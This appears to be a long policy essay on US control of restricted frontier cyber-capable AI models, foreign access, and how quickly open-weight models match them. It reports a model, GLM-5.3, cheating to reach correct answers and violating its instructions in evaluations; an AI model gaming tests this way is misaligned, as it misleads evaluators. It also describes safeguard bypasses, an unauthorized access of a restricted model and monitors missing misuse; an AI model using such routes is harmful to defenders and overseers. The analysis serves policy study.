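Companies and governments are accountable in different ways. By October, Anthropic had published reasons it might reject an applicant, but it kept sole discretion over each case. The US government answers to voters and courts, yet it published no criteria for its June order. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments in its position to publish their criteria and procedures, and to define in law which uses of frontier AI need state oversight. A foreign hospital would still have no vote, but it could plan around published rules.

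### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published a theory of why a state would want such control and what it risks by using it. They studied global networks such as the messaging system banks use to send one another payment instructions. Much of the traffic in these networks passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. They named this use of networks "weaponized interdependence".

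Woodward and Rogoyski apply this to hosted AI, where the hub is a handful of models and the cloud services that run them. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. The June order closed a chokepoint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* likens it to China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. Because the order bound the model's supplier, businesses that used different cloud platforms all lost access to the models at once, and having a second cloud provider did not protect them.

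The panopticon effect is especially worrying in security work. If the US government obtained the user data that Anthropic retains, it could learn where foreign networks are weak. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but a foreign ministry has to consider the possibility before it uploads its code.

The theory also predicts that using this power drives others to leave. Each cutoff gives the states that see it more reason to pay for an alternative. Leaving is easier for AI than for payments in one respect, because a hospital can change models on its own, while a bank needs its partners to move to the new network too. But building a model as good as the old one is much harder. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, and that no country was close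 enough to the United States in data centers or chip production to give the administration second thoughts.

American developers also depend on their foreign customers, which should make the government reluctant to cut those customers off, but this did not prevent the June order. Woodward and Rogoyski answered the objection that the order was an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. In September it intervened again, against a British government institute.

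### What outsiders asked for and what they got

The European Union took five months to get one agency access to Mythos. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments used daily, according to The Next Web. No European institution could see the findings. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that the EU would secure access "if needed" once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August.

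Commission officials then traveled to San Francisco, and by June 1 Anthropic had told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). This was only an offer, though some reports treated it as if ENISA already had the model. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides still had to agree on what would count as secure access on the European side. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* adds that they were negotiating how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend, a practical instance of the panopticon problem.

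On September 10 Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. It still had no access to Anthropic's newer version, Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Anthropic made its offer before the AI Office's powers took effect, so enforcement cannot explain the offer, though the prospect of it may have helped.

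The three-month delay between offer and access probably did little harm to software that Europeans share with Americans, because fixes by Glasswing members reached everyone. Those fixes did not help systems used only in Europe. Losing half of a six-month lead would raise the remaining exposure of these systems from 49% to 69%, under the earlier formula with six-month repairs.

Britain began in a better position, since its AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview in the spring, though British users lost Fable 5 in June like everyone else. In late September the White House asked American developers to stop giving the institute new models, arguing that the United States should test American companies' systems first. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели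 для проверки* (2026), which cites Politico. About two weeks later the administration reversed itself, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House had issued no formal order, but its request interrupted the work of one of the few outside bodies able to check developers' claims.

Other leaders raised the matter at the G7 summit in France, days after the June cutoff. Axios reported that on the eve of the summit Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said it was "never a good idea to have one option". Legion, a legal AI startup, sued because its developers in Canada had lost access in the cutoff.

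President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognized the danger of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their products were switched on and off like a light, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, attended as a guest. According to Silicon Canals, he and Macron asked what happens to an economy when a foreign government can switch off the models it depends on.

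The G7 leaders discussed a plan to give selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, partly to help them build stronger defenses against China, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Their joint statement was vaguer, promising closer coordination and asking officials to study the effects on finance and jobs, as iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports. On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from its license requirement for Mythos 5, and on July 1 the foreign public regained access to Fable 5, the filtered model. Access to Mythos 5, which is less filtered, still required approval. When NATO met in Ankara in July, Washington was still deciding which allies could use the most cyber-capable models, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*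 (2026).

Allies were meanwhile helping to secure the inputs to American AI through Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to protect supply chains for chips and other materials. Japan, South Korea and Britain belong to it, and India joined in February. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several European governments signed up in late June, even as the White House restricted their access to frontier models. In November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration that set up five working groups on protecting sensitive technology, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

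Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will receive different versions of the same American systems, much as American companies shipped weaker encryption abroad in the 1990s. In September, ENISA had access to Mythos 5 but not 5.1. This fits the prediction, although one agency's wait for one update is weak evidence of a policy.

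### The GPS precedent

The American satellite navigation system, GPS, shows how allies respond when they depend on something another state can withhold. The US military stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to cause this duplication. They think American assurances are even less credible for AI, because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

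Galileo is a better guide to what outsiders will want than to what they can achieve. Europe's system began offering services only in 2016, but a navigation satellite does the same job for years after its launch, while an AI model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. At that rate, a state that spent $100 million to match the best model of one year would have to spend about $1.2 billion to match the best model two years later.

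### What states outside can do

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state except the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier AI. They recommend more modest measures instead.

| Option | What it provides | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees | Notice, consultation and exemptions for allies | Political concessions | The other government can break its promise |
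| Locally run open-weight models | A fallback that no foreign government can switch off | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Weaker at building exploits than the best closed models |
| Pooled computing | More capacity than a small state could afford | A €200 billion target for the EU's main program | Imported chips and expensive electricity |
| Basic security | Protection against the weaknesses behind most break-ins | No overall estimate | Does not find new flaws |

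The guarantees would resemble those that states negotiate for energy and weapons supplies, with published grounds for restricting access and remedies if it stops. Dependent states can bargain with their role in chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chips. But threatening to withhold them could backfire. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* warns that more export controls could make advanced models harder or more expensive for everyone to build.

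A guarantee can require concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a huge AI campus with American chips. Britain's experience in September shows that a close relationship is no substitute for a guarantee, although good diplomacy may have shortened the interruption. Woodward and Rogoyski think the remaining risk for a country with Britain's resources is mainly diplomatic, because it can buy most of the technical protection available to it.

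To rely on an open-weight model, a state needs its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run it. It can lose access to a copy on someone else's cloud as quickly as to a closed model. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialized chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. At the same price per chip, 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million, which almost any government could afford. Serving many ministries, hospitals and utilities at once takes far more chips, which is why the figure in the table is larger. The Daily Star cites a McKinsey estimate that local AI services can cost 10% to 30% more, and treats the difference as an insurance premium.

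A stored copy of an open-weight model is only partial insurance, because the developer may keep the next version closed. In July, reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models drew protests from American startups and from companies including Microsoft and Nvidia. A state with a stored copy would keep it whatever the American and Chinese governments did, but it might never get a better one. Woodward and Rogoyski say that a model that trails the frontier provides a minimum level of capability, not parity. They advise operators of critical systems to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to practice switching to the local model before they need it.

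Pooling computing capacity appeals to states that cannot afford much of it alone. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed sharing it with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The EU's program, InvestAI, plans four or five large data centers with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have slightly fewer chips than one American cluster, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had in mid-2026. They would also rely on imported chips, and industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

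In June the European Commission announced a wider package that aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years, but it has not confirmed who will pay. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford doubts that Europe should join the race at all and suggests smaller, more efficient models.

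National projects elsewhere also depend on other countries. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for more than two-thirds of disclosed spending on sovereign AI. Japan funds selected domestic models as a fallback while staying within global supply chains, and India concentrates on models for its own languages. About 70% of the projects in one international index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that owns its data center may still need US permission to obtain the chips.

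Of the four options, only basic security needs nobody's consent. The AI-assisted campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They judge that a pound spent on fixing these almost certainly protects a poorer state more today than a pound spent on training a model. It would therefore make sense for such a state to fix the basics first, then store a capable open-weight model, and then negotiate for the frontier models that neither can replace. Joint computing could support the second step, but it looks like the least promising of the four as a way to match the frontier.

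### China's position

American AI companies do not officially allow Chinese users, but many Chinese researchers have used American models through proxies abroad, and the Chinese authorities tolerated it. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that this began to change by July, when Chinese officials told people to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws let the United States monitor users. Chinese leaders also fear that the United States could use such models to attack their networks, and American officials fear that Chinese users could use American models to attack theirs.

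China still gets some protection under restricted access because it benefits when the makers of global software fix their flaws, as China Books Review's *Before parity* noted shortly before the May summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. But Beijing has encouraged domestic alternatives, partly because the United States had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from Google's Android. Glasswing members have little reason to look for flaws in Chinese software and report them, while an American intelligence agency has a strong reason to look for them and keep them secret. The essay adds that the Chinese government's surveillance demands have given the country's large platforms an unusually large attack surface. Software that protects China from American sanctions may therefore make it more vulnerable to American hacking, though this is an inference from how the platforms work rather than a finding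 from tests.

China also has its own models and its own ways to restrict them. Compliance Week notes that Beijing published rules for approving model releases in 2023 and would need to add little to them, while Washington assembled its controls within a month. MacCarthy describes China as moving toward closed models for approved users. Jamison (2026) is more cautious in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, citing reports that Beijing was only considering tighter export controls. Two days after both articles appeared, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, so China had not yet closed off its strongest models.

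This matters to the countries that treat Chinese models as insurance against Washington. CEPA reports that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. But customers who switched to Chinese models would depend on Beijing for each new one, as they now depend on Washington for American models. Jamison sees an opportunity for the United States to deny advanced models to its rivals and sell them as widely as possible to everyone else, so that other countries build their economies on American technology.

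### Proposals for an arrangement with China

*Before parity* suggests using Mythos to test the code of important Chinese companies on a negotiated list. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, with a cap on how much the model could process. Institutions in allied countries would face fewer limits. The American and Chinese governments would also agree to give defenders time to catch up before wider release whenever a model clearly surpassed the state of the art. If a Chinese model overtook the American ones, Beijing would have to show the United States the same restraint.

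Such tests could make Chinese hospitals and banks safer without giving anyone in China control of the model. But the companies would have to show their source code to American engineers, and Beijing could not be sure that they had reported every flaw they found. The catch-up period has a similar weakness, since each government would have to trust the other to admit that it had built a stronger model. The essay itself expresses doubt that serious talks on control are possible until China has comparable capabilities, and it makes deeper cooperation conditional on changes in China's behavior in cyberspace.

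MacCarthy proposes shared testing instead of shared access. A neutral body would set standards for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and approved auditors would test models from both countries before release. The United States could apply the rules to Chinese open-weight models by requiring American cloud companies and download sites to host only certified ones. People could still download uncertified models elsewhere. Certification could nonetheless preserve trade that both countries value, since many American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, use Chinese models. But it would address mutual suspicion more than unequal capability, because it would not give Chinese defenders access to Mythos.

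The two governments may want to discuss different subjects. A participant in unofficial talks writes in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that in discussions of AI safety, the Chinese side is mainly concerned with existing issues such as American chip restrictions and rules on content. Mythos makes agreement on chips harder. *Before parity* expects it to increase pressure in Washington for tighter chip controls to delay a Chinese equivalent, and expects Beijing to regard such controls as a breach of the two presidents' October 2025 truce. The essay offers the supervised code tests in exchange for Chinese restraint, but Beijing may well consider a few tests too little in return for the chips it needs to build its own Mythos.

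## How long a restricted capability stays exclusive

The value of a bargain with Beijing or a head start for defenders depends on how soon someone else has a model as good as the restricted one. A foreign intelligence service may build or steal such a model secretly. Open-weight releases are much easier to date, and they give everyone the capability at once. Researchers therefore use the lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate how long a restricted capability stays exclusive.

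### Measuring a lag in months

A test score does not convert directly into time. To get a figure in months, researchers give open and closed models the same tasks. When a new open-weight model appears, they look back for the first closed model that did as well. The lag is the time between the two releases:

lag = date the open weights came out − date a closed model first reached that score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models using a general index of AI ability, which covers much more than hacking. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

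The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a strong open-weight model comes out, so a measurement taken just after a release will be smaller than one taken just before the next. The 64-day figure is the lead time, because anyone could download a model with that level of ability from November 4. The 93-day figure is how old the best downloadable level of ability was on December 3.

### The AI Security Institute's estimate

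AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, applies the same method to hacking. The institute gave open and closed models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks needed only a technical background, while eight would normally need someone with more than ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts at each task.

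GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. It performed similarly to them at every level of difficulty, which is stronger evidence of a match than a similar average alone. V4-Pro, from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI's overall estimate was 4 to 7 months. The upper figure comes from "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which AISI had tested Mythos Preview. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI considers this evidence weaker than its short-task results because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It is also hard to tell from a stalled attack whether the model lacked a hacking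 skill or couldn't sustain a long task.

In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months behind closed models. The lag has probably shortened since then, but the 2026 figure depends on two models, and both matched closed models older than Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had in the spring.

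The open-weight models were also cheaper. At list prices, one full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. But more attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro made less progress on the network than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

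### Why Kimi K3 looked both close and distant

The first evidence on whether open-weight models would repeat the spring jump came the same month. Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before Moonshot published the weights. The table combines results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the closed models' average score from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

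| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through "The Last Ones" | Step 11 of 32 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Full completions of "The Last Ones" | None reported | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

ExploitBench gives a model some credit for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, more for reading and writing memory at will, and the most for running code of its choice. Kimi K3 scored nothing on the last stage, so its 32% came entirely from the earlier ones. A software maker testing its own product would find that earlier work useful, but an attacker who wants to take over a browser needs the last stage.

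Long attacks, by contrast, magnify small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attack, a model that got through each step 93% of the time would complete the whole attack about once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did. To complete it 65% of the time, a model would have to get through each step 98.7% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, but these assumptions are roughly right. They imply average progress of about 12 steps at the lower success rate and 26 at the higher, compared with the 17 and 28.5 that the institutes measured.

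The lag depends on which of these results is being matched. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released. It completed the network attack about 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was the first model to complete it. But in the spring, Mythos Preview had also exploited 21 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws to run its own code, and Kimi K3 had not matched that. As of July, this ability was known only to have stayed exclusive for more than three months.

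GLM-5.2, by contrast, lagged less in cyber ability than in overall ability. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber ability.

The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. This is the right comparison for approved users, who get models with fewer filters. An attacker without approval must choose between a filtered closed model and the open-weight Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. For that attacker, Kimi K3 may already have been more useful in July.

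### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two stronger open-weight models followed within months. On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then compared it with Mythos Preview, which their company had restricted in April. They concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits by itself, and that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

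Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it makes the April restriction look farsighted and a competitor look careless. But a separate measurement gives a similar date. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests and found that GLM-5.3 matched the level closed frontier models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as a comparison with "today's best" open-weight model, which suggests counting back from October. That would place the matched level between mid-March and mid-April, a range that includes April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Measured from that range to late August, when Z.ai planned to publish the weights, the lag would be about five months.

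*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks but violate its instructions in separate evaluations. GLM-5.3's scores therefore need some caution, because a score that includes such shortcuts overstates hacking skill. A shortcut that worked on a real target would still be useful to a criminal.

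On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than the old ones, including real-time antivirus. On the first, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. That difference is too small to rank the models with so few attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once, and neither model finished the hardest network. Two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking test that month, so others were apparently ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5.

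Faisal (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplies it. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July, while the models anyone could download had become more capable.

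### Reconciling the estimates

| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Simulated network (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Cyber index (Barry, October) | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of about March or April | 6 to 7 months |
| General index (Raschka, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 by December 3 |
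| New simulated networks (AISI, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The last two rows describe the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about two months behind in general capability and about five months behind in hacking. Quoting Raschka's two-month figure in an argument about cyberattacks therefore makes the lead look too short. General indexes also disagree with one another. Raschka used one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on another of the firm's indexes the model scored 55 in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

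Public tests may also overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers train their models on material resembling the public questions. The benchmarks cover many subjects, so these results do not show that the cyber estimates are too low, but they are a reason to give more weight to tests that developers cannot see in advance.

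The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Counting from the public release of Fable 5 in June, instead of the start of Glasswing in April, would shorten the measured lag by two months, even though the head start for defenders in Glasswing began in April. A government that wants to know how long a developer alone had the capability would need to count from an earlier date, because Anthropic had already drafted its announcement by March.

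Judging by both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new hacking capability has stayed exclusive for about five months after the first restricted access. In late May, Anthropic's researchers still expected exclusivity to last another six to twelve months. If GLM-5.3 counts as a match for Mythos Preview, it lasted about three months from then.

### Old abilities spread while the newest stay scarce

An open-weight model that matches the closed frontier of five months ago still trails the current frontier, which has since advanced. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research that rated models by how long the hacking tasks they could handle would take a human. Since 2024, that length had doubled every 5.7 months for leading models, and open models trailed by about 5.7 months. If both figures held, the best closed models would continue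 to handle tasks about twice as long as the best open models could, but the length of task that open models could handle would still quadruple in a year.

Attackers can also make up some of the lag by letting a model use more tokens. When the researchers raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens per task to ten million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's rate of progress, a gain of that size would otherwise take about ten months. Not every model will benefit as much, since GLM-5.2 stalled a third of the way through AISI's network with a limit of 100 million tokens.

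A ransomware gang breaking into a hospital's neglected network needs only a model good enough for that network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded in July that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Keeping GPT-6 Cyber exclusive does little to protect such a hospital, except that software suppliers can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them.

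Having the newest model matters more when the target is well defended, as when an intelligence service attacks a well-protected ministry. If the ministry has already searched its systems with a newer model than the attacker's, the attacker will mostly find flaws that the ministry has fixed. The ministry keeps this advantage only while it continues to get newer models and fix the flaws it finds with them. An ally that receives each new model months late, as ENISA did, loses much of this protection.

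A lone attacker may have to wait longer than either. The largest open-weight models need dozens of specialized chips, so someone working at home must rent computing power or wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the general performance of frontier models within a year.

### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

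A few months' difference in the length of the lead would matter to defenders. Under the earlier formula with six-month repairs, extending the lead from four months to seven reduces the remaining exposure from 61% to 45%.

American developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Tighter export controls might lengthen the lag, but recent Chinese models improved without a new base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai attributed all of the model's gains to post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model after its main training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* likewise describes its model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training. Post-training still takes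 chips, but it allowed Z.ai to follow GLM-5.2 about two months later with a model much better at hacking. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes the company's skill as the simplest explanation for how such a small model kept up, and export controls cannot remove that skill.

**Distillation.** Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at building exploits. Anthropic's filters blocked advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would contain few good examples. If so, the filters on public models slow the spread of the skill as well as its misuse. The timing makes this theory somewhat less likely, because Fable 5 came out only five weeks before Kimi K3 and was offline for part of that time. However, Moonshot could have copied earlier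 Claude models too.

Blocking distillation would not stop the capability from spreading. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw hacking ability rise steadily as it scaled up post-training. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks among its training exercises. Anthropic had seen something similar with Mythos Preview.

**Decisions about publishing weights.** AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced limits on Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability in October, before publishing the model's weights. Maier describes how the company removed security-related data from two stages of training and then measured the effect on an internal test of building working exploits. Removing the data doubled the failure rate, but the version for release still solved 81% of the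 tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the data.

Moonshot also says that it does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's results are consistent with the company's statement. If Moonshot applies the same standard to later models, anything it publishes will lag behind public closed models by at least three months, but no other developer has to follow that rule.

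Developers might also stop publishing their best weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run course of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since somebody has to pay for each new one. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, the best remaining open-weight model by Raschka's measure would be Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1. It was 175 days behind on the general index, so the lag would roughly double. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk reportedly does not cover open ones so far, so the US government might not prevent such American releases.

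Closing the weights would mainly affect criminals and small states. Moonshot and Z.ai would still have their models, and the Chinese government could still ask to use them.

If American developers keep their strongest models private for longer, they and any agencies they work with will have exclusive use of them for longer. The public frontier would then advance more slowly, and open-weight models would seem to be catching up on a measure like Raschka's. A shrinking lag could therefore mean that Chinese developers are moving faster or that American developers are holding more back, and it is impossible to tell which from public test scores alone.

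## Whether restricted models stay out of adversaries' hands

All these estimates measure how long adversaries must wait for a comparable model of their own, but an adversary who can use the restricted model does not have to wait.

| How exclusivity fails | What an adversary gets | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes over an approved user's account or gets in through a supplier | Sustained use with few filters | Until the provider notices |
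| An adversary poses as a legitimate customer | Sustained use, at the level the checks allow | Until the provider notices |
| A user bypasses the safeguards on the public version | A few answers, or sustained use if the bypass works broadly | Until the provider blocks the method or closes the account |
| A rival developer trains its own model on the answers (distillation) | An imperfect copy of some abilities | Permanently |
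| Someone steals the weights | A full copy without safeguards | Permanently |
| A developer fails to contain its own tests | Usually no access to the model, but possibly data that the model exposes | Until the developer stops the test |

Even brief access to a restricted model can have lasting effects. Mythos Preview could write an exploit overnight, so someone who used it undisturbed for two weeks could stockpile exploits. These would keep working after the provider closed the account, until users installed fixes.

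### The unauthorized access of April 2026

The first known leak of Mythos Preview happened on the day Anthropic announced the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat group had gained access to it. One worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, to guess where to find the model. Its members had reportedly not used the model for attacks, but they had used it continuously for about two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

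Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to The Next Web, had no evidence at that point that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. This interim finding covered where the intruders had been, but not what they had asked the model to do or whether anyone else had used the same route.

An intelligence service would have more skill than the chat group that got in and would try harder to stay hidden, so the lack of any report that one has gained access is only weak evidence that none has. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had, but the group's access doesn't prove that, because an insider helped it. If the group had been working for a foreign government, American defenders would have had no lead over that government.

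The case also shows that automated monitors, which mainly check for harmful requests, are likely to miss a person who uses someone else's access for harmless work. Anthropic's later rules on login and company-controlled devices address this problem more directly than a better monitor would.

### The suspected Chinese access

In June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that, according to one anonymous source, the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The source did not make clear which group it was, how it might have gained access or what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their discussions of the export controls.

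Fortune (2026) describes the same Semafor report differently, as a suspicion that the group had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5. If so, the group got past the filters on the public model, not the vetting for the restricted one. Neither version came with public evidence.

The other suspicion concerned a customer to which Anthropic had given access. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relays a Washington Post report that the US government had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos 5. Anthropic then told officials that it had also given access to about 50 more, and took several days to name them. They included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

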